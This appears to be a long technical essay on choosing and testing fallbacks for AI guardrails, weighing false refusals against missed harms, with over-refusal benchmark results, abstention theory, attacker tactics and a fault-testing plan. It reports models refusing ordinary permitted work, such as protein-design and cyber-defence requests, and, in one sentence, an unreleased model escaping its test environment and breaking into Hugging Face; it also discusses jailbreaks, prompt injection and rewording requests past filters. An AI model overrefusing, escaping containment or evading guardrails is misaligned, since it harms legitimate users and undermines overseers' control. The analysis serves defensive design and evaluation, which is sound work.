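| Reduced answer | 3,340 | 6,940 | 402,940 |

When the loss from a missed harm (*L*) is only 10, the stronger judge does barely better than letting every request through. When *L* is 10,000, blocking does far better than any other response, because all the others let some harm through. Letting requests through gives the lowest overall loss when *L* is below about 9, the stronger judge does between 9 and 208, and blocking does above 208.

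These results depend on how good the judge is at unfamiliar cases, and operators rarely know this. If the judge missed half of the harmful requests instead of a fifth, the loss from using it would be 11,490 when *L* is 100, which is more than the loss from blocking.

Human review compares poorly because it costs three times as much as a false refusal. If both mistakes were ten times as costly and the price of review stayed the same, the total cost would be 44,900 with review, 45,900 with the stronger judge and 98,000 with blocking. Review would then be slightly cheaper than the stronger judge, even though the ratio of *L* to *c* would be unchanged. An operator therefore needs to compare the costs of mistakes with the price of review, as well as with each other.

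### When nobody knows how likely harm is

The operator is unlikely to know that 2% of unfamiliar requests are harmful. They can't get that figure from the guardrail's score, and attackers may raise it once they learn how the system responds.

Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. It recommends a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A guardrail could likewise require more confidence to pass a request than to block one, but setting the two thresholds well would require labelled examples of the unfamiliar input.

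Elkan offers a correction for the case where only the share of harmful requests has changed. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the base odds are the odds that a request is harmful before anyone reads it. Suppose developers calibrated the guardrail on traffic that was 2% harmful, and only 0.2% of Swahili traffic is harmful. The correction would lower a score of 0.04 to about 0.004. But it assumes that harmful requests still look like the old harmful ones, and harmless requests like the old harmless ones. A new language breaks that assumption.

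The operator may not need an exact probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, observe that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. In the worked example with *L* at 100, the stronger judge has the lowest expected cost for any harm share between about 0.19% and 4.1%. If the operator is confident that the true share is in that range, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the choice. The same approach works for uncertain costs. Drummond and Holte (2005) describe comparing classifiers by expected cost over a range of cost assumptions.

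If the range is too wide to settle the matter, the filter can choose the response with the least bad worst case, but this usually favours blocking, because the loss from blocking can't exceed *c* per request. Minimax regret is a gentler method. For each possible harm share, it measures a response's regret, which is how much greater its loss is than that of the best response. It then chooses the response whose largest regret is smallest.

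Suppose the harm share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the other numbers stay the same, with *L* at 100.

| Response | Cost at 0.1% harmful | Cost at 5% harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 9,990 | 9,500 | 8,990 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 50,000 | 40,500 |
| Human review | 30,550 | 32,975 | 29,550 |
| Stronger judge | 1,700 | 11,475 | 1,975 |
| Reduced answer | 3,197 | 12,850 | 3,350 |

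Blocking has the lowest worst-case loss, at 9,990, but its largest regret is 8,990, because letting everything through would have led to a loss of only 1,000 if few requests were harmful. The stronger judge is the best option under minimax regret because its largest regret is the smallest.

Worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't always favor blocking, but the result can depend on the range of values considered. Minimax regret would favor blocking too if the harm share could exceed about 8%, or if the loss from a missed harm could be as high as 10,000. In the second case, at a harm share of 5%, the judge would miss 100 harmful requests, for a total loss of a million. An operator who considers extreme losses from missed harms should also consider extreme losses from false refusals, such as when a farmer who was refused breathes in fumes while looking for help elsewhere.

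*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes capping how often the classifier abstains, so that nobody has to specify probabilities or how bad each kind of error is. Cunningham and colleagues similarly limited the share of ordinary conversations their classifier could refuse. A cap is practical, but it still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. An operator who won't refuse more than 1 harmless request in 1,000 accepts whatever harm gets through at that setting.

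### How often systems refuse harmless requests

Complaints like those about Fable 5 show that false refusals annoy people, but not how common they are. Researchers measure how often they occur using collections of harmless requests, and the rate varies a lot between collections. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 1.4% of 805 ordinary prompts and 2.2% of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false refusal rate of 4.8% for its own guardrail on XSTest, which includes harmless uses of alarming words, such as "killing" a computer process.

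A filter that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. In *Safety Reconstructed*, ShieldGemma flagged none of the harmless prompts that contained words typical of prompt injection, while Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. But on the *TRACE* benchmark, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged harmless material at a much higher rate than they missed harmful material.

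Accepting more false refusals doesn't necessarily reduce missed harm. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between the share of harmless requests a model refused and the share of harmful ones it answered unsafely. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and answered 0.2% of harmful ones unsafely, while Airavata's rates were 40.7% and 11.7%. Many of these models are small and old, and the rates describe their own refusals, not those of separate guardrails. Still, an operator with a system like Airavata could probably reduce both kinds of mistake by replacing it.

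False refusals are much more common in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the same task but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe or a toxin. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

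Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of these harmless requests as Opus 4.6 (33.3%). It could not have caught more of the riskiest group, because Opus 4.6 already refused every request in it. Many of those riskiest requests could also come from legitimate researchers. Anthropic reports that the later Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on general harmless requests, but its rate in biology could still be high.

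These rates don't measure the consequences of each refusal. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can end a multi-step automated research process. If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of a false refusal, about 40% of runs will fail.

The people who most need an answer may be the most likely to be refused one. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a public-health chatbot that could answer "Are vaccines safe?" but could not respond when a patient said they had heard vaccines cause autism and asked if it was true. Azure's filter blocked the question before the model could correct the mistake. A volunteer moderator suggested rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to the model.

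### When a refusal stops a defender

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence that a false refusal can lead to serious harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these requests, but 43.8% of those about strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, which rarely use language that resembles an attacker's. The figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and newer models may behave differently.

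In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's usual cloud model then refused to help investigate the breach. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, argues that caution often favours attackers, because they can choose models that don't refuse them.

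If refusing a defender lets an attack succeed, the harm from a false refusal (*c*) may be nearly as large as the harm from a missed attack (*L*). The threshold for blocking, *c* / (*c* + *L*), then rises towards 50%. Widely available open models also raise the threshold by lowering *L*, but only for tasks they do well. Neither argument applies much to instructions for making poisonous gas, since few people need them urgently to stop an attack.

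### Access by verified identity

One way to help defenders is to verify who they are before they make requests. Suppose *L* is 100 times *c*, so the system should block any request that is more than about 1% likely to be harmful. If only 1 in 5,000 requests (0.02%) from verified security researchers is harmful, the system can allow those requests.

Telling the model about one's job doesn't work and may increase refusals. In the tests by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Rewording the refused requests to omit the authorization lowered the first rate to 13.7%, although models might have accepted some of them on a second try without the rewording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect in criminal law, where claims of legal authority increased refusals. There may be good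 reason for a model to discount such claims, because attackers make them too.

Companies have therefore started checking users' identities outside the conversation. When OpenAI announced its programme for security researchers, it acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Anthropic gives vetted users looser safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program. In September 2026, it planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future".

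Verification reduces false refusals but places new burdens on users. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer ./techtipsy describes how Anthropic's coding agent found a security flaw in the developer's own product and was then stopped while fixing it. To apply for an exemption from the block, the developer would have had to hand over an identity document, wait several working days, and give up any exemption from data retention, and the application might still have been refused. The developer fixed the flaw with an open-weight model instead.

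This is one angry customer's account, but the incentive is clear. If applying is as much trouble as 50 false refusals, it is worthwhile only for a user who expects more than 50 without it. Full-time security researchers may well apply, but a developer who checks security twice a year probably won't.

### Who pays

The totals in the worked example don't show who bears the losses. The operator pays for reviewers and computing, but users bear most of the losses from false refusals, and the victims of attacks bear most of the losses from missed harms. An operator that counts only its own expenses will therefore underestimate the losses caused by blocking.

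False refusals also fall unevenly on users. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the collection. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Missed harms varied by group too. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group.

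If the system blocks every unfamiliar input, speakers of rarer languages could lose far more than English speakers. With Feng and colleagues' best detector before its repair, that policy would have blocked nearly everyone who wrote in Swahili and barely affected English speakers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* notes that there is little research on false refusals even in mid-resource European languages, and that OR-Bench's original refusal detector worked only in English.

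Abstaining can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, even when it makes a guardrail more accurate overall. Suppose a guardrail gets 50 of 1,000 English requests wrong (5%) and 20 of 100 Swahili requests wrong (20%). It passes its 210 least confident cases to a person. Because it is overconfident in Swahili, only 10 of these are Swahili requests, 3 of them errors, while 200 are English requests, 40 of them errors. Among the cases it still decides, the error rate falls to 1.3% in English but only to 18.9% in Swahili. The overall error rate halves, but the Swahili rate goes from 4 times the English rate to about 15 times. An operator should therefore report error rates and false refusals separately for each language, including the cases that people decide.

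### Why nobody knows what a missed harm costs

Researchers can estimate how often a system refuses harmless requests by sending it some. They can't measure *L* in the same way, because that would mean giving people dangerous help and seeing what they did with it. An operator also rarely learns what happened after its system gave an answer, whereas a bank knows how much a fraudulent payment was worth.

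Even an operator that investigated every missed harm might learn little about the average damage, because that average could depend on very rare events. Suppose 1 missed harm in 10,000 does a million units of damage and the rest do none. The average is then 100 units, but an operator that investigated 1,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of finding no damage.

It is also hard to tell how much difference an AI's answer made. A poisoner might have found the same instructions in a library, or failed to follow them. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether strict biology filters keep attackers from getting meaningful help or mainly hinder legitimate research.

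Developers can partly fill the gap by testing what a model can help with. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This makes a large *L* more plausible in those fields, but it doesn't show how many people would try or how many would succeed.

Operators can still work out how bad a missed harm would have to be to change their choice. In the worked example, blocking is better than using the stronger judge once a missed harm is worse than about 208 false refusals. An insult clearly isn't that bad. If 1 in 100 people who received instructions for a poisonous gas used them, *L* would exceed 208 as long as one attack was worse than 20,800 false refusals. Most people would probably agree that an attack was worse if the refusals were only a nuisance, but they might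 hesitate if some of the people refused were farmers with a leaking tin.

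## What changes when an attacker chooses the inputs

The farmer writes in Swahili because they speak it and would do so whatever the fallback was, while an attacker chooses Swahili, or a cipher, because of how the system responds to it. Once attackers can predict how the system responds to unfamiliar requests, those who want that response send more such requests. The share of harmful requests that an operator measures therefore depends partly on the fallback in use at the time.

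In the worked comparison, 2% of 10,000 unfamiliar requests were harmful, and the stronger judge gave the lowest total loss. Suppose attackers raise the share to 20%, and a missed harm still counts as much as 100 false refusals. The total loss, measured in false refusals, is then 8,000 for blocking everything, 200,000 for letting everything through, 40,400 for human review, 41,400 for the stronger judge and 42,400 for reduced answers. Blocking everything is now by far the best choice, because the stronger judge misses 400 harmful requests instead of 40.

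Blocking the requests becomes better than relying on the judge once about 4.1% of them are harmful. If there are 9,800 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, attackers would only have to add about 215 more harmful requests to reach that point. Some might do so just to make the operator refuse everyone else.

When the operator does block, attackers will probably try something else, and the harm share may fall to 0.1%. Based on records from that period, letting requests through would have led to a loss of 1,000, compared with 9,990 for blocking. But if the operator stops blocking for that reason, the attackers will return. The operator should instead compare responses using the harm share each one would attract. If blocking would attract 0.1%, the stronger judge leads to a smaller loss only if it would attract less than about 4.3%.

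These totals count every missed request as a separate harm. This exaggerates the damage one persistent attacker can do, since a poisoner needs the instructions only once. But persistence also makes a judge less effective than its miss rate suggests. If the judge has a 20% chance of missing each harmful request, independent of the others, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

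### What each fallback offers an attacker

| Fallback | What the attacker gains | What it costs the attacker | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Other people lose service | Getting text into material that other people's sessions read | Users with harmless requests |
| Let through | An answer the guardrail might have stopped | A disguised request, which may get a worse answer | Victims of whatever the answer helps with |
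| Ask a person | A long queue, or a tired or unsuitable reviewer | Many requests and accounts, and the risk that a reviewer notices | Users who are waiting, reviewers, and victims of missed harms |
| Ask a stronger model | Higher bills and delays, or a judge with a known weakness | Usage charges, and getting past a better judge | The operator, users who are waiting, and victims of missed harms |
| Give a reduced answer | A model that may be easier to manipulate, or part of a dangerous answer | Less capable help | People whose agents the attacker manipulates, and victims of misuse |

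An attacker gains nothing by getting their own request blocked. To benefit from blocking, they have to interfere with someone else's session, which is difficult if a chatbot reads only what its user types but easy if an agent reads public web pages. With the other four fallbacks, an attacker can benefit by triggering the fallback on their own request.

Some attacks work against either default, as Zhou and colleagues showed in their online shop.

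### Guarantees for a classifier that can abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves guarantees that a classifier can meet even if an attacker can send it any input. Earlier work had mostly assumed that attackers make small changes to normal inputs.

In one setting, a classifier learns from *n* labelled examples of normal traffic. An attacker who knows those examples, the classifier and its code can then replace any number of *n* new inputs. The system receives the whole new batch without labels, classifies some inputs and rejects the rest. It needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it, and a thousand copies may look suspicious even if a single one doesn't.

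Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining batch. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of the batch it gets wrong and the share of normal inputs it rejects are each at most

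*ε* = √((2*d* / *n*) × log₂(2*n*)) + (1 / *n*) × log₂(1 / *δ*)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A linear probe that reads 1,000 activations has a *d* of about 1,000. To reduce *ε* to 5% for such a probe, an operator would need about 20 million labelled examples and a batch of 20 million requests.

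The theorem is a good argument for examining unfamiliar requests in groups. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could do this daily. A guardrail's operator could find hundreds of near-identical requests the same way, although the system would already have answered some of them.

The guarantee is much weaker for a guardrail than it sounds. The 5% error rate is a share of all requests, so if 1% of requests are harmful, the guardrail could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the family labels everything correctly. No classifier that reads only the text can do this if the farmer and the poisoner use the same words. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and rejections below 10%, up to a constant factor.

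The limit on rejections protects only people whose requests resemble the training data. For a new kind of traffic,

rejection rate ≤ rejection rate on normal traffic + distance between the two kinds of traffic

where the distance runs from 0 for identical traffic to 1 for traffic with no overlap. If Swahili requests don't overlap with the training data, the system could reject all of them without violating the theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when the training data underrepresents a group of people, and recommend collecting more varied data instead.

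Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the method also performed poorly in practice with deep networks under a strong attack. Their own method, which also combines rejection with access to the test batch, reached 73.9% accuracy against small changes to images. The best earlier result, for a classifier without those advantages, was 66.6%.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

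Spotting that someone has tampered with an input seems easier than working out the right verdict on it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small. Suppose a detector labels a normal input correctly and, if an attacker changes that input by a distance of up to *ε*, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with that detector can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to *ε*/2:

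1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within *ε*/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original input, which is within *ε*/2 of the altered one. Anything else the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

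The search would take far too long to run, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors for altered images and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector was claimed to be 75% accurate at a distance where the implied classifier would also have scored 75% and the best real one scored 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attacks adapted to the detector.

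An operator should be as sceptical of a claim that a detector catches nearly all attacks as of a claim that a guardrail judges them all correctly. AdaptiveGuard's high detection rate, for example, is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new jailbreak designed to evade it.

The proof applies to any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of words an attacker must add, remove or replace. It is less useful when an attacker rewrites a whole request, because a distance that large also separates many harmless requests from harmful ones. The proof also doesn't imply that inputs that are unfamiliar by accident are hard to detect. Feng and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all Swahili conversations, whose writers weren't trying to make them look familiar.

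### Attacks mixed into ordinary traffic

A guardrail usually has to decide on each request as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model of this situation. Each input is either a random sample of normal traffic or injected by an attacker, and the classifier doesn't know which. It gives a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Wrong labels always count against it, but abstentions count only on normal inputs.

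The results depend heavily on whether the classifier knows in advance what normal traffic looks like. If it does, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that over *T* inputs it can achieve

mistakes ≤ *d* × log(1 + *β*) / log(4/3)

average wrong abstentions ≤ 2*T* / *β*

where *β* is any positive number the operator chooses. Their method keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far, and measures how much uncertainty would remain after each possible label for the new input. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that leaves more uncertainty, so that if it is wrong, the correct label removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. With a million inputs, a *d* of 10 and *β* set to a million, it makes at most 480 mistakes and an average of no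 more than two wrong abstentions, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects.

Without that knowledge, the classifier does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that for some families, even with a *d* of 1, the total number of mistakes and wrong abstentions grows in proportion to √*T*. In their proof, the attacker divides the traffic into about √*T* blocks. Only one block is normal, and the classifier can't tell which, so it can't know when it can abstain without penalty.

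Blanchard and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who plans everything in advance, the best general trade-off is about *T*^*α* mistakes and *dT*^(1 − *α*) wrong abstentions, where the operator chooses *α* between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, the operator in the example could have about 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 wrong abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 100,000 wrong abstentions.

Operators should therefore collect examples of unusual but harmless traffic before attacks begin. A few hundred labelled examples in each language would fall far short of covering all normal traffic, but they would be more trustworthy than examples collected during an attack.

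The guarantees are weaker when attackers adapt to what the system does. For a linear classifier with *p* numerical inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' limit on wrong abstentions over *T* requests includes a factor of *p*⁵ × (log *T*)⁵. With ten inputs and a million requests, that factor far exceeds the number of requests, so the guarantee is useless at that scale.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also covers attackers who adapt and can choose the labels as well as the inputs. This is closer to moderation, where people may disagree about the right verdict. Its method limits how many more mistakes the classifier makes than the best fixed rule in its family. With one setting, both these extra mistakes and the wrong abstentions grow roughly as *T*^(2/3) over *T* inputs, or about 10,000 in a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best rule is poor,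 the total number of mistakes can still be high.

This work makes two assumptions that are badly wrong for a guardrail. Abstaining on an attack does harm if it takes up a reviewer's time or delays other users, and an attacker can make the system abstain as often as they like. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) does assign a fixed penalty to every abstention, but its method requires the whole batch of inputs in advance.

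The other assumption concerns feedback. Blanchard et al. and Montasser also study a version in which the classifier receives the correct label only when it doesn't abstain. A guardrail that escalates to people gets almost the opposite feedback. A reviewer labels the requests it abstains on, but it rarely gets a label for the requests it lets through.

### Countermeasures and their drawbacks

Limiting how many fallbacks each account can trigger works only if extra accounts are hard to get. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of only about 670 each. If each account could trigger five human reviews a day, together they could request 120,000 a day, 12 times what the 56 reviewers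 in the earlier example could handle.

Attackers can also buy access to other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Long Yue (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* that sellers offer access at discounts of up to 97% and some replace a banned account for free. A ban then costs the attacker little and may lock out the account's real owner.

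Account limits can also hurt people whose requests are always unfamiliar. If every Swahili message counts towards a limit of five, the farmer will be cut off at the sixth. Counting only requests that a reviewer has found harmful would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop someone from flooding the queue with harmless ones.

A system could choose its response at random so that attackers can't predict it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can backfire. If a random defence stops an attack with probability *p* on each independent try, it stops all *N* tries with probability *p*^*N*. A system that blocks a request 90% of the time has about a 90% chance of letting it through at least once in 22 tries. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so sending an identical request again doesn't help the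 attacker.

Lucas and colleagues tested an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. When an attacker could try repeatedly, it was less accurate than a version that always used the same noise. Randomness did help another defence, which was 88% accurate under attack with random noise and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern, although alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

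Checking requests at random makes more sense than allowing them at random, because each further attempt then makes the attacker more likely to be caught. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of answered requests and always recognizes an attack, someone who gets answers to 50 harmful requests has about an 8% chance of escaping notice. This helps only if being caught has consequences, and a free replacement account largely removes them.

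Matching the fallback to the severity of the possible harm is probably the best general countermeasure. If a missed harm is only ten times as bad as a false refusal, using the stronger judge still gives a lower weighted error total than blocking when 20% of requests are harmful (5,400 compared with 8,000). The operator therefore needs to switch to blocking only for more serious harms, and users making other requests can keep a more useful service.

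The objection is that attackers will try to make a dangerous request look minor, much as Montreuil and colleagues fooled a router into choosing the wrong judge. Judging severity by an agent's actions avoids this, but with a chatbot the only evidence is the wording of the farmer's question.

Finally, the system can make refusals less informative by leaving out scores, categories and the name of the filter that intervened. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out which change to a request brought it closer to approval. But an attacker who keeps repeating the same request against a random defence only needs to know whether it worked, and any useful answer reveals that. Delays also reveal information, since a six-hour wait suggests that a person was involved.

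Vague refusals also don't give honest users a reason they could act on. A reasonable compromise is to give the reason without revealing how close the request came to passing. An attacker would then learn that Swahili triggers the fallback, but they could find that out anyway by sending a few harmless questions.

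## How to test the fallback before it is needed

A guardrail can pass an ordinary accuracy test while its fallback is broken. Suppose the fallback handles 0.5% of traffic and gives the wrong result every time. In a random sample of 2,000 requests, it would run about ten times, and the system's overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. If the sample comes from the same sources as the training data, the fallback may not run at all, because every request is familiar. Accuracy tests also tend to call the classifier directly and skip the surrounding software, where Cunningham and colleagues found bugs that worked as jailbreaks.

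An operator therefore has to test the fallback separately. The plan below covers the trigger that starts it, the code that then runs, the judge that receives the request, and the system as a whole. The pass marks are examples, since the right ones depend on how much harm each mistake does.

| Part | Measure | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Share of the guardrail's mistakes that start the fallback, and share of familiar traffic that does | At least 80% of mistakes in every held-out family, and at most 1% of familiar traffic |
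| Branch | Share of deliberate faults that lead to the result in the written policy | All of them, with a log entry for each |
| Receiving judge | Mistakes on cases with known answers, and waiting time in a surge | At most 10% of harmful cases missed in each language, and 95% of urgent cases decided within 15 minutes |
| Whole system | Total cost of mistakes with the fallback on and off, and attacks that exploit the fallback | A lower cost with it on, and no repeatable attack after 500 hours of paid attempts |

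### The trigger

Researchers often pool several collections of prompts and set aside a random part for testing, so the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a guardrail's score. Fomin pooled 18 public collections, about 105,000 prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models. With a random split, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one collection at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, meaning the chance that a harmless prompt would score higher than a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

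A classifier can do well on a random split without learning much about attacks. Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and another classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A classifier can therefore often label a prompt correctly by recognizing its collection. The Llama classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the emails in a harmless collection from the company Enron after training on similar emails, and 17.4% without that training.

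The pass mark for the trigger applies to each family, not to the average, because averages can hide large differences. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help, but when each was new to the classifier, it caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. Results also depended on the model. The classifier for Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

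Splitting the data by date tests a different kind of novelty, inputs that appear after training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have put some later jailbreaks into the training data and hidden most of this increase. The data is old and covers only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand for general use. Attackers who adapt to the detector would probably evade it more often.

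Piet and colleagues also retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts. This reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. But each retraining changes which inputs the guardrail can judge, so the operator should repeat the trigger test afterwards.

To test the trigger on the Swahili question, the operator would remove all Swahili text, not just one collection, from the training data of both the guardrail and the off-distribution detector, retrain them, and then send Swahili requests. Fomin warns that the results will be too optimistic if the left-out collection was built the same way as the rest. The operator should do the same with whole topics, such as chemistry, and whole families of attack, such as ciphers. An operator that buys a finished guardrail can't retrain it, which is why Feng and colleagues trained their own guards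 for MOOD. Such an operator can instead write new test prompts or collect prompts that appeared after the guardrail's release.

Current detectors would probably fall short of the 80% mark. In MOOD, the best combination of detectors caught only about 11% of the unfamiliar harms that the guard alone had missed. An operator with similar results shouldn't rely on the trigger to handle dangerous topics. The operator could, for example, send every chemistry question to a stronger judge, even those that seem familiar.

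The test also needs plenty of harmless unfamiliar inputs. Of the 145 new prompts on which Young tested guardrails, only 10 were ones that a guardrail should allow. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. For 10 tests that is 26%, and for 300 it is 1%. A guardrail that allowed all ten of Young's harmless prompts could therefore still refuse a quarter of similar requests.

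For these harmless inputs, the operator should also measure how long users wait after the trigger fires and whether they get a useful answer, because a false alarm that only starts a quick second check does little harm.

### The branch

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose and checking what the system does. The operator first has to write down what each product should do when the failure occurs, because the correct response for a tool that summarizes meeting notes may be wrong for a chemistry assistant.

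| Fault | How to cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Late verdict | Delay the guardrail's reply past the time limit | Whether a late "unsafe" can still stop the answer |
| Crash | Stop the guardrail in the middle of a request | Whether the system blocks the request, passes it or loses it |
| Oversized input | Send a file just above the scanning limit | Whether the system scans part of it and passes the rest |
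| Unreadable verdict | Have the guardrail return a paragraph instead of a verdict | Whether the software treats this as "safe" |
| Overloaded fallback model | Use up the model's quota | Whether the user gets a clear refusal or an empty reply |
| Wrong setting | Name a model that doesn't exist | Whether the application carries on without the guardrail |

Unreadable verdicts do occur. Young found that two of the ten guardrail models sometimes wrote the harmful content themselves instead of classifying the request. Software that looks only for the word "unsafe" would let such a request through.

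Similar faults can have opposite results, so each needs its own test. According to Google Cloud, a request on the Agent Platform continues unscreened in a region that doesn't offer Model Armor, but fails with an error in a region that lacks the customer's Model Armor template. Files also need several tests. LiteLLM's software, which connects applications to many companies' models, blocks attachments above Model Armor's 4 MB limit, according to its documentation. It also blocks files that users supply only as links, because it has no contents to scan, but customers can change a setting to let linked files through unscanned.

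The operator should run these tests on a copy of the system first and then repeat a few in the real service, whose settings may differ. The pass mark can be 100% because the policy specifies the right result in advance. Tests of crashes and delays are worth repeating many times, since the result can depend on exactly when the crash or delay happens.

### Refusals that look like successes

Claude's refusals arrive as successful responses, so error handlers don't catch them. The problem is worse in batch jobs, which process many requests together. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded", and its automatic fallback doesn't work for batches. A company that translates 10,000 safety leaflets overnight could find 200 of them empty the next day, even though the job reported no errors.

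Anthropic recommends counting refusals and answers from the fallback model separately, and sending an alert when the two counts differ. This can miss unanswered requests, because after a fallback, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without another refusal. Suppose there are 1,000 refusals, and the fallback model answers 900 of those requests. If it also answers 100 later messages sent straight to it, both counts are 1,000, although 100 refused requests got no answer. The operator should therefore leave those later messages out of the comparison. They can be identified by their API usage records, which have no entry for the model originally requested.

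Developers also need to test every way their software calls the model. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls that an agent's tools make, and an error handler that resends a request may leave the setting out. A test that sends one message through the main chat window would miss both problems.

To test the fallback, a developer needs a way to trigger a refusal on demand. Anthropic used to publish a test string that did this without a dangerous request, but outsiders could use it too, and the company's current instructions no longer include it. Frichette describes a second official test string, meant for a different feature, that didn't work reliably in limited testing. A developer should therefore check that a test string produces the expected response before trusting the test.

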